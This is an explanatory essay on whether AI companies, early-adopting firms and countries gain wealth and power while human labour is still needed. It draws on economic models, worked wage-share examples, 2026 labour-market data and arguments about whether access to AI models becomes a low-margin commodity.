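# Whether AI Firms and First Movers Gain Power While Human Labour Is Still Needed

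## The claim and the terms it uses

AI companies train large computer models and sell access to them to businesses, governments and the public. As the models take over work that employers now pay people to do, income and influence may shift, and economists, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about who will gain. One view is that the winners will be the companies that build the models and the businesses and countries that use them before others do. Its proponents think a large shift of power could happen while many jobs still need people.

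### The industry in December 2026

Three American companies make the leading models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million from a year before, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Other companies' software also uses Google's models, and that traffic had grown by 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute.

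The models answer questions, write software and work as agents, which carry out a job over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's September announcements included agents that can take on continuing responsibilities. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models had gone in two years from barely finishing one line of code to writing nearly all the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic.

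Investors value AI firms highly. Palazzolo reports in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that in the autumn OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public.

### The claim in its general form

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) is one of the few general accounts of how AI could concentrate power in a few hands. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-run effects of AI, and she wrote the piece for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers.

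Her argument starts from wages. If AI can do much of the work people are now paid to do, the value of their labour falls, and more of the economy's output goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and company shares.

She then notes that big projects need many workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads a project that size has to persuade many people that it is worth doing, or at least tolerable. A small group with a large AI workforce would not have to. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar said that a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and that organisations become clumsy as they grow. Adding copies of an AI system takes only more money and more compute, the chips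 and data-centre capacity that AI runs on.

In the last step, the first AI developer to automate AI research might set off a feedback loop in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. If its rivals were far enough behind when this began, the developer might gain a lead they could not close. Hadshar thinks wealth and capability on this scale could let a few people influence or bypass existing institutions.

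She presents all this as a serious risk that may not happen. The feedback loop might fizzle out, and competition might keep giving everyone access to better models. She also said in the interview that if AI stayed at its present level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her more extreme scenarios rest on the prospect that AI will eventually do most or all human work, so an argument about the years before that point needs separate support.

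### The transition period

The transition period is the time when AI does a growing share of work but some valuable tasks still need people. Human labour becomes obsolete only when machines can do every economically valuable task more cheaply than people.

Nobody knows how long the transition will last. In a survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that such forecasts are not firm. The survey also predates the models of 2026. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

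The distinction matters first for wages. If machines do 90% of a job, a worker who spends all day on the remaining 10% can, in the simplest case, produce ten times as much as before, and pay may rise with output. Amodei uses this arithmetic to describe farming before the combine harvester. He doubts that AI will repeat the pattern for long, because developers look for the tasks their models do badly and train the next model on them, often within months. Until models can do those tasks well, though, people can still sell their labour for them.

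Workers can also refuse to supply their labour, individually or in a general strike, and Hadshar calls labour a valuable good that nobody can seize from its owner. According to TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, workers won higher wages and the 40-hour week because the economy depended on them. Companies also need customers, most of whom pay out of their wages, and governments tax those wages. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs add in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Civil servants can delay a minister's orders, which an obedient AI system would not do.

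Legal rights are a separate protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that people keep the vote and the power to regulate AI through their representatives. People disagree about how well those rights would hold up without economic leverage. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the whole population.

This leverage can shrink gradually and unevenly. A strike by electricians may still stop a city after a strike by bookkeepers no longer causes much disruption. Autor and Thompson think a country could plausibly reach a political crisis well before labour is obsolete if workers' share of national income fell steeply over the next decade or two. They point out that American lawmakers already treat adults without jobs with suspicion and place punitive restrictions on them, while workers count as contributors with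 a right to make claims. People therefore keep real bargaining power during the transition, but it may not be enough.

### Wealth, market power and political influence

Stead and Hobbs, who follow the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. This definition covers three things a company might have more of, which writers on AI often treat as the same. Wealth is the value of what the company or its owners possess. Market power is the ability to raise prices or dictate terms without losing most customers. Political influence is the ability to change public decisions, such as laws, budgets and appointments.

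Wealth, political influence and market power do not always grow together, as Anthropic's case shows. Amodei writes that the company spoke up for AI regulation and export controls even where these were at odds with government policy. Over the same year its valuation rose more than sixfold, while the government, as he describes it, supported extreme anti-regulatory policies. Anthropic also did not gain a captive market, since OpenAI and Google sell competing models. This account comes from the company's own chief executive, and Anthropic may have had successes in Washington that he does not mention, but its rising valuation did not secure the policy it had asked for.

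Amodei is uneasy about where this leads. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said that power had gathered in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who led them. These companies may soon drive much of the economy, but whether they will also govern it is a separate question.

### Three kinds of first mover

A first mover is whoever builds or uses a new capability before rivals do. A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from being early, as distinct from being better or having more money. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, won many users by being early, reaching a mass audience before Gemini existed. It still had over a billion monthly users in June 2026, but its market share fell below half for the first time that month, as Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Being early did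 not stop Google, which already had a very large business, from entering later with Gemini and gaining on ChatGPT. Google's search and related services alone brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Developers are the first movers most people have in mind. Their possible advantages include technical knowledge, early access to their own best models, and customers who are used to their products.

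Early users are companies that adopt AI before their competitors. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists earlier learning, higher productivity and room to expand into new markets as possible gains for them. Their interests can conflict with those of AI developers. For example, an insurer that learned to settle claims with AI agents two years before other insurers would benefit from low prices for those agents, while the developer would benefit from high ones.

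Countries can also be first movers. Hadshar notes that factory machines shifted power towards the countries that industrialised and, within them, from landowners to capitalists. A government with the leading developers or the data centres on its territory can tax them, regulate them and buy from them for its armed forces. Such a country might gain a great deal even if its AI companies made little profit, and might do so at their expense.

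### The argument in five premises

The claim that AI developers will gain power during the transition needs all of the following to be true.

1. AI takes over many tasks while other valuable tasks still need people.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of capital.
3. AI developers keep a large part of that income, and do not lose most of it to suppliers, to the businesses that use AI, or to customers through lower prices.
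4. The leading developers' advantage over their rivals lasts or grows.
5. The gains become influence over public decisions.

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is easy to miss because readers can mistake "owners of capital" and "AI companies" for the same people. Amodei imagines a world of very powerful AI in which revenues are about $3 trillion a year and personal fortunes reach well into the trillions. In his scenario, AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build applications on top of the models share that revenue, but he does not say how they would divide it. *How to Count AIs* treats where the gains go as a hard economic question whose answer depends on several elasticities (measures of how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices) in several markets.

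If premise 3 fails, income may still move from workers to owners, and those owners may still acquire political influence, but they would be different owners. They could be chip companies, for example. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Google also develops AI models, so it could lose as a seller of models but gain by renting out its data centres. People can also build large fortunes before AI profits arrive. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of American GDP, which would be some $600 billion today, and Amodei notes that Elon Musk had already passed that mark before AI had had most of its economic effect. Workers would do better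 if competition passed the gains on as lower prices, since they would recover as customers part of what they lost in pay.

If premise 4 fails, no single developer could count on staying ahead, and the argument would no longer support the scenario in which one company outruns everybody. Developers as a group might still prosper, provided they were few enough to avoid competing their profits away. Hadshar allows for this when she says that AI may enrich a whole sector instead of one company. A brief lead could also bring a lasting advantage if the leader used it in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a company or country that buys up rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials or sites for power generation before others see their importance.

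A lasting technical lead might bring influence even without large profits, because a government that relied on one developer for its most capable systems would have reason to listen to that company. Premise 3 is therefore essential to the argument that developers gain power through wealth, but less so to the argument that they gain it through expertise. If developers could keep neither the income nor the lead, there would be little reason to think that they in particular would gain power. The argument about workers and owners would still stand, because it depends on the first two premises and on how much workers can still charge for the tasks that machines don't do.

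## What workers keep while some tasks still need people

What workers can charge for tasks that machines don't do depends on how much the rest of production needs those tasks and how many of them remain. Progress in AI can make the remaining tasks more valuable but also reduce their number, so wages might rise or fall during the transition.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that still needs people and limits how much the automated tasks can add to output. If AI reads every scan in a hospital within a second, the hospital still can't operate on more patients than its surgeons have time for. An extra hour of a surgeon's time is then worth more than before, because the hospital needs it to turn faster scans into more operations.

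Some tasks still need people because AI can't yet do them, and others for reasons that have little to do with ability. In Patel's podcast interview *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, said that clients pay a lawyer partly so that somebody takes responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules keep people in other jobs. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch, expects such barriers to give way eventually, since societies have often changed their minds about whom they trust with a decision.

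AI's lower-quality work can also hold automation back. Trammell described a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which AI could do nine-tenths of a job, but less well than a person, so an employer might prefer to automate none of it. He added that, by the same logic, once AI does most of a job faster and more reliably than a human, a person doing the last tenth may slow down the whole process, and the employer may do without that person.

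The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. An input's share of income grows as it becomes more plentiful if the elasticity is above 1, but shrinks if the elasticity is below 1, because its price then falls faster than its quantity grows.

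### A worked example

Suppose that production takes a long list of equally important tasks. AI does a share *a* of them and people do the rest. There are *A* units of AI labour, spread evenly over AI's tasks, and *H* units of human labour, spread evenly over the others. A unit of either kind gets the same amount done. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (a²/A + (1 − a)²/H)

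This is a harmonic mean, the average that gives a driver's speed over legs of equal length. A driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour can't average 60, however fast they drive the other half. The slowest tasks limit output in the same way.

Let *H* be 1, and suppose employers compete for workers, so the wage equals what one more unit of human labour would add to output. The wage is then Y²(1 − a)², and labour's share of income is the wage divided by output, or Y(1 − a)².

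In the starting case, AI does half the tasks (*a* = 0.5) and there is as much AI labour as human labour (*A* = 1). The two terms in the denominator are 0.25 each, so output is 2. The wage is 1, and labour's share of output is 50%.

If AI labour then grows tenfold while AI keeps doing the same tasks, output rises to about 3.6, the wage to about 3.3 and labour's share to 91%. The total income of AI's owners falls from 1 to about 0.3, because the price of each unit of AI labour falls to a thirtieth of what it was.

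In the final case, *A* stays at 10 but AI takes over most of the remaining tasks, so *a* = 0.9. Output triples to about 11, but the wage falls to about 1.2 and labour's share to 11%. The owners of AI receive 9.8. More AI on the same tasks favours the people who do the remaining tasks, but the owners of AI gain the advantage when it takes over more of those tasks.

| Tasks AI does | AI labour | Output | Wage | Income of AI's owners | Labour's share |
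|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 91% |
| 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 11% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 6.9 | 93% |
| Able to do all | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last two rows show how much the final tenth of tasks can matter. With 1,000 units of AI labour, people receive 93% of all income if only they can do that tenth. If AI can do those tasks too, people and AI become interchangeable, output is *A* + *H*, and labour's share drops to 0.1%.

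However, the list of human tasks is unlikely to stay fixed while AI labour grows a hundredfold. In the second row, a unit of human labour already costs a hundred times as much as a unit of AI labour, which gives firms a strong reason to automate more tasks. *a* and *A* will probably grow together, and labour's share will depend on which grows faster.

Wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls. Workers in the third row earn slightly more than those in the first, but their share of income is less than a quarter of the first row's. They could live a little better and still have much less economic weight relative to the owners.

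The example assumes that all workers are alike and can move immediately to whatever tasks remain. A bookkeeper can't become a surgeon in a month, so a few people with the right skills might receive most of the increase in pay. The result also depends on the assumed elasticity between tasks. If customers readily switched from things that need people to things that don't, that elasticity would be above 1, and more AI would lower labour's share even if it took over no new tasks.

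Demand matters within a single occupation too. Imas told Patel that when AI does nine of the ten tasks in a job, employers will hire more people for it only if the product gets cheaper and customers then buy a lot more. He thought demand for software might respond enough to lower prices for this to happen, at least for now. Patel gave farming as a counterexample. It became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so its share of the economy shrank.

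### Trammell and Patel on full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from around the start of 2026, Trammell and Patel ask what would happen once no tasks needed people. The essay responds to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to keep growing until a war or another shock interrupts it.

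They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra capital, such as hammers, is worth little without workers to use it, so when the rich accumulated capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. They compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if all of them keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. In the second row of the table, the owners of AI are in the same position.

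A good deal of evidence supports this account. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has ranged from 20% to 40%. Even industries that look highly automated rely on people further back in the supply chain. Trammell told Patel that, counting the labour behind the machines and parts, capital receives only about half of the income from American computers and electronics, and that this share has been very stable.

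They argue that the old limit on inequality disappears once robots and computers can do everything workers do. An extra robot no longer needs an extra worker, so robots stay useful as their number grows, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those among the richest at the time who saved the most and invested for the long run. Gains made during the transition would therefore matter long afterwards, because they would determine who started the next period rich.

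Few households are well placed to earn income from the capital used to build computers and run robots. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and it contributes nothing to building computers or running robots.

They add that companies increasingly make their returns before the public can buy shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that the firm doesn't want to reveal. Large investors can afford to investigate such a firm and small ones can't, so the gains from its early growth go to founders, early employees and private funds.

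Trammell was less worried about this in the later interview. He said that, excluding the smallest companies, private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. Anthropic has since filed to do so. A public listing lets ordinary savers share in later growth, but they will have missed the rise in value before the listing.

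These arguments apply at different times. Unequal access to private companies already matters and would still matter even if AI never replaced another worker. The claim that capital's share of income rises towards 100% requires full automation. Trammell and Patel themselves say that if some important goods still need human labour, demand for that labour could soar and its share of income might even increase.

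The historical estimates offer only limited reassurance about the period when some tasks still need people. In the worked example, labour's share falls to 11% while a tenth of tasks still needs people, with the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 throughout. The estimates mostly reflect what happens when firms get more machines or cheaper ones, and are much less informative about what happens when machines can do new kinds of work.

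### The replies from Albrecht and Thompson

Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could make capital a much better substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income, but he objects that a rising share is still a long way from 100%. He thinks labour's share could reach zero only if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital accumulated without end.

Capital accumulates only while it earns enough to satisfy savers. Albrecht assumes they want 3% to 5% a year for waiting, on top of compensation for the value their machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model makes this year's obsolete, and he thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible. With 3% for waiting, a machine would have to earn 33% a year, and new machines would have to keep earning that much however many already existed. If they didn't, investment would slow and capital's share of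 income would settle below 100%.

In the intermediate case, which Albrecht calls "Scenario B", capital's share of income rises to 50%, 60% or even 70%, but labour still matters. He expects the economy to spend a lot of time there even if it later goes further. Workers would still face a huge change if their share fell from 60% to 30%. But his point about obsolescence suggests that capital's owners could have much less to spend or save than its share of income implies. If a machine has to earn 33% of its value a year and loses 30% of that value, about ten-elevenths of its earnings only cover the loss.

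He also rejects the essay's main remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, the tax leads them to invest in fewer machines, and workers earn less when they have fewer machines to use. Trammell and Patel had acknowledged that the tax would slow growth but argued that it would still be worthwhile. The disagreement matters most during the transition, when most people would still live mainly on wages.

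The technology writer Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the machines. He also found it odd to imagine AI that powerful still obeying human owners and today's property laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Dos Capital*, which lists unstated assumptions in the essay, including that people rather than AIs go on owning most capital. Both objections concern full automation, but during the transition people still need incomes and courts still enforce property claims.

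Thompson's other two arguments do apply to the transition. The first is that people have found new and better-paid kinds of work before, which is why the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% 200 years later. The second is that people value things because other people made them. He expects good AI art to make human art more desirable, and he pointed out that Sora, OpenAI's video app, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind more than ten apps built around people.

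Imas has some experimental support for the second argument. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas suspects that buyers had been paying for a connection with the artist. The result is some evidence about one-off and personal services, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis, but weak evidence about work in which customers never meet the worker. He told Patel that economists lack the data to say how many jobs depend on this preference.

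Trammell thinks new machine-made goods will probably take up most of the extra spending, though he allows that it could go either way. He imagined a Mongolian economist of the distant past who foresaw automation and concluded that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Thompson's history of farming similarly leaves out the possibility that machines will do the new work too. New work replaced old work because machines couldn't do the new work, but developers intend general-purpose AI to learn new tasks as they appear.

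### The "messy middle"

The interview also covered a scenario that policy researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle", in which AI puts many people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them.

Trammell thought this possible only within a narrow range. Suppose AI replaces a worker who earns $100,000 a year. If the chips and electricity cost $95,000, the employer saves $5,000, far too little to replace the lost salary. If they cost $5,000, there is $95,000 to share out. He doubted that AI would be good enough to displace people on a large scale while staying only slightly cheaper than they are. The worked example supports him on this point. In the third row, AI takes over more tasks and the wage falls from 3.3 to 1.2, but a fifth of the AI owners' income would restore it.

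A government would still have to collect that money and decide who gets it. Patel pointed out that officials can't tell exactly who lost a job to AI. He also doubted that voters would accept paying a former Meta employee $200,000 a year when many workers earn much less.

Imas thinks one of the worst outcomes would be for workers to move, a few at a time, into jobs that pay less, because governments might do little about it. He thinks they would treat a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points as a national emergency and respond quickly, as they did during the COVID pandemic. His example of the gradual shift is American telephone operators, whose jobs companies automated between 1920 and 1940, long after the technology existed. The operators found other work, mostly at lower pay and often with too few hours.

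This gradual change would not require full automation, or even very capable AI. It also wouldn't show up clearly in the unemployment rate, so the evidence on jobs has to include pay and hiring.

### Income and jobs in 2026

The share of American income that goes to workers is at a record low. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first full year below 50% since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster.

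A different official measure of labour's share, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). AI probably doesn't explain most of this decline, because at least 7 of the 11 percentage points were lost years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists also disagree about how to measure labour's share. Imas mentioned research which found that it hasn't fallen at all if the accounting rules are kept constant.

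The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off. They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its earlier pace.

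*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It uses payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. It finds no evidence of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

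This is what you would expect if AI had taken over the routine tasks companies used to give beginners, while senior staff kept the tasks that needed judgement. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect. The patterns weaken when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the effects are smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

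In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue that interest rates, the main rival explanation, affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in November of that year, so any decline that started earlier must have had another cause.

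Imas, however, told Patel that "you really have to squint" to find any effect of AI in economy-wide data from Yale's Budget Lab, and that jobs for junior software developers were still growing, only more slowly than before. He called graduates' complaints about the job market anecdotal. By contrast, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes data in which some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

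AI may be affecting pay even where employment isn't changing. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to measure exposure to AI. They estimate that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners had no significant decline.

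Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo, and their data end in 2025. Their finding and that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues could both be true, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of most occupations, and a drop in their hiring might not show up in an occupation's total employment. Lower pay with unchanged employment also resembles the slow drip that worries Imas.

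Even at face value, these effects are small beside the fall in labour's share. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, a figure they consider conservative. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that would lower labour's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and each would have paid $100,000, the loss would be $150 billion, or just under half a point. AI may be changing who gets hired, but so far it hasn't reduced pay enough to explain most of the shift in income from workers to owners.

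### Owners of capital and AI developers

Owners of capital can also gain without AI developers gaining. Most of the long fall in labour's share of income happened before companies began selling chatbots, so that income must have gone to other owners.

Developers also would not keep all of the 9.8 units of income in the third row of the worked example, because they must pay suppliers and compete with rivals.

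In a speech at Yale on November 12, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that continued competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that small businesses could use to grow (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Otherwise, he said, a few winning companies might collect most of the gains for their owners, and labour's share would keep falling.

Imas drew a similar contrast between electricity and social media. Every business needs electricity, but most of its benefits went to the people and companies that used it, and the power company in New York doesn't have much political or social influence. Social media also reached almost everyone, but the platforms kept the profits. If AI turns out like electricity, shareholders in banks, insurers and manufacturers could do very well while the companies that train the models earn about as much as a utility.

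## How much of AI's value its developers can keep

AI developers that only sell access to their models could end up with modest profits, like a utility's, because the price they can charge depends on what else their customers could buy as well as on how useful the models are.

### Value creation and value capture

Value creation is the benefit a product brings, minus what it costs to supply. Value capture is the part of that value the seller keeps as profit. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 to have a contract checked, and a model can check it with $5 worth of computing. Each check creates $95 of value. If the developer charges $60, it keeps $55 and the law firm gains $40. If it charges $5, it keeps nothing and the law firm gains the whole $95.

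That price depends a lot on competition. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens when two companies sell identical products and each can supply the whole market. If one charges $60, the other can take all its customers by charging $59. The first company then has a reason to charge $58, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to eliminate all profit.

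A developer pays to train a model before it sells anything, and the training cost is the same whether customers use the model once or a billion times. A price equal to marginal cost therefore covers the electricity and chip use for each job, but none of the training.

Developers can profit more if their models differ in quality. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer when the best model does it and $80 when a rival model does it. If the rival's developer charges only the $5 it costs to run its model, the customer comes out $75 ahead. The best model's developer has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $25. If its model also costs $5 to run, it makes $20 on a task worth $100.

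Once a rival catches up, customers can get $100 worth of work for $5, so the leading developer can't charge more than that. Customers then keep what used to be the developer's profit, even though its model is as good as before.

| The customer's best alternative | Customer's gain from the alternative | Most the leader can charge | Leader's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival model whose work is worth $80, for $5 | $75 | $25 | $20 |
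| A rival model whose work is worth $95, for $5 | $90 | $10 | $5 |
| A rival model whose work is worth $100, for $5 | $95 | $5 | $0 |
| A person whose work is worth $100, for $70 | $30 | $70 | $65 |

The leader's profit depends on the gap between the models, however good both are. If progress made the task worth $1,000 with the best model and $980 with the rival, the leader could still charge only $25. AI could therefore become far more useful without becoming more profitable to sell.

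The leader also has to recover its training costs before the gap closes. If training cost $1 billion and each task brings in $20 above running costs, the model has to do 50 million tasks. At 10 million tasks a month, that takes five months.

### The case that model access is a commodity

In their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, argue that AI models are becoming commodities. Commodities are products so similar across sellers that buyers choose mainly on price. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create enormous value, but they think competition will eventually push the price of model output towards marginal cost.

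They argue that the AI market is unusually close to the one Bertrand described. At least three developers have stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. New methods spread quickly, so the developers' costs are similar too. Developers can also serve customers almost anywhere, so they lack the local monopolies that often let railways charge more.

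Developers would also struggle to keep prices high by agreement, because cheaper models just behind the frontier would undercut them. Some of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Customers also lose little money, time or data by changing supplier, and software tools already let a business send each request to whichever model it prefers.

Narayanan and Kapur contrast this with Apple, which has kept its margins high partly by advertising qualities that are harder to compare, such as ease of use, instead of competing on ones buyers can measure, such as processor speed.

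They also looked at six industries that needed huge investments in infrastructure: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In America, demand for railways outgrew capacity, and investment in them earned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860, counting both direct and indirect returns. Then capacity caught up, competition reduced margins and many railway companies went bankrupt. During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically make a net profit of only 2% to 4% of revenue, although air travel has benefited businesses of all kinds.

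Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are partial exceptions. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, sign them to minimum-spend contracts and offer services that are hard to replace. TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips.

Two exceptions out of six is a lot, especially because they are the two industries closest to AI. Narayanan and Kapur argue that both needed either high switching costs or very little competition, and that sellers of model access have neither. They expect developers to look for the same protection by moving into applications, which is a different business from selling access.

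Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks instead that regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecoms companies didn't keep more of the value they created. If he is right, those cases are a poor guide to AI developers, whose prices no regulator controls. But regulation is a less convincing explanation of the telecoms crash, since companies had built far more capacity than they could sell.

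Narayanan and Kapur calculate that developers couldn't make up for thin margins by selling a great deal. They assume that the industry invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure, has five years to recover it and earns a net margin of 5%. It would then need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

This calculation seems too pessimistic. Accountants normally subtract the year's share of equipment costs when calculating net profit, so a company with a 5% net margin has already covered that share. Spread over five years, the investment comes to between $0.8 trillion and $1.6 trillion a year. Revenue would have to cover that as well as electricity, staff and research, which is still a demanding target but much lower than this calculation implies.

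Narayanan and Kapur are also describing where the industry will settle once large training runs stop producing much better models, a point they accept it hasn't reached yet. Much of the transition period could come before then. If Trammell and Patel are right that early fortunes decide who starts the next period rich, a few very profitable years before then could have a lasting effect.

### Scarce compute and better models

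SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapur about how long high margins can last. It expects a shortage of compute to sustain them.

Bertrand's argument holds only if each seller can supply the whole market. A rival whose data centres are full can't take the leader's customers, however low its price. Those customers' best alternative may then be a person who charges $70. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, the leader can charge $70 even if a rival's model is just as good.

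Narayanan and Kapur think new data centres and more efficient models will end the compute shortage. Even while the shortage lasts, a developer may not keep the extra profit. It benefits if it signed a long contract for compute before prices rose, but if it has to rent at today's prices, the data centre's owner can take much of the gain.

Anthropic has been in both situations. Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Anthropic said in a filing with the US financial regulator that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

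A developer can also charge more because its models are better, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers have been paying well above marginal cost. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. Customers therefore paid nearly $7 for every dollar Anthropic spent on serving them, which suggests that the market had not yet reached Bertrand's outcome.

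Anthropic spent most of that margin on building its next models. Over the same six months, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, or about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. Serving customers took about 15 cents. After staff and other costs, the company made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

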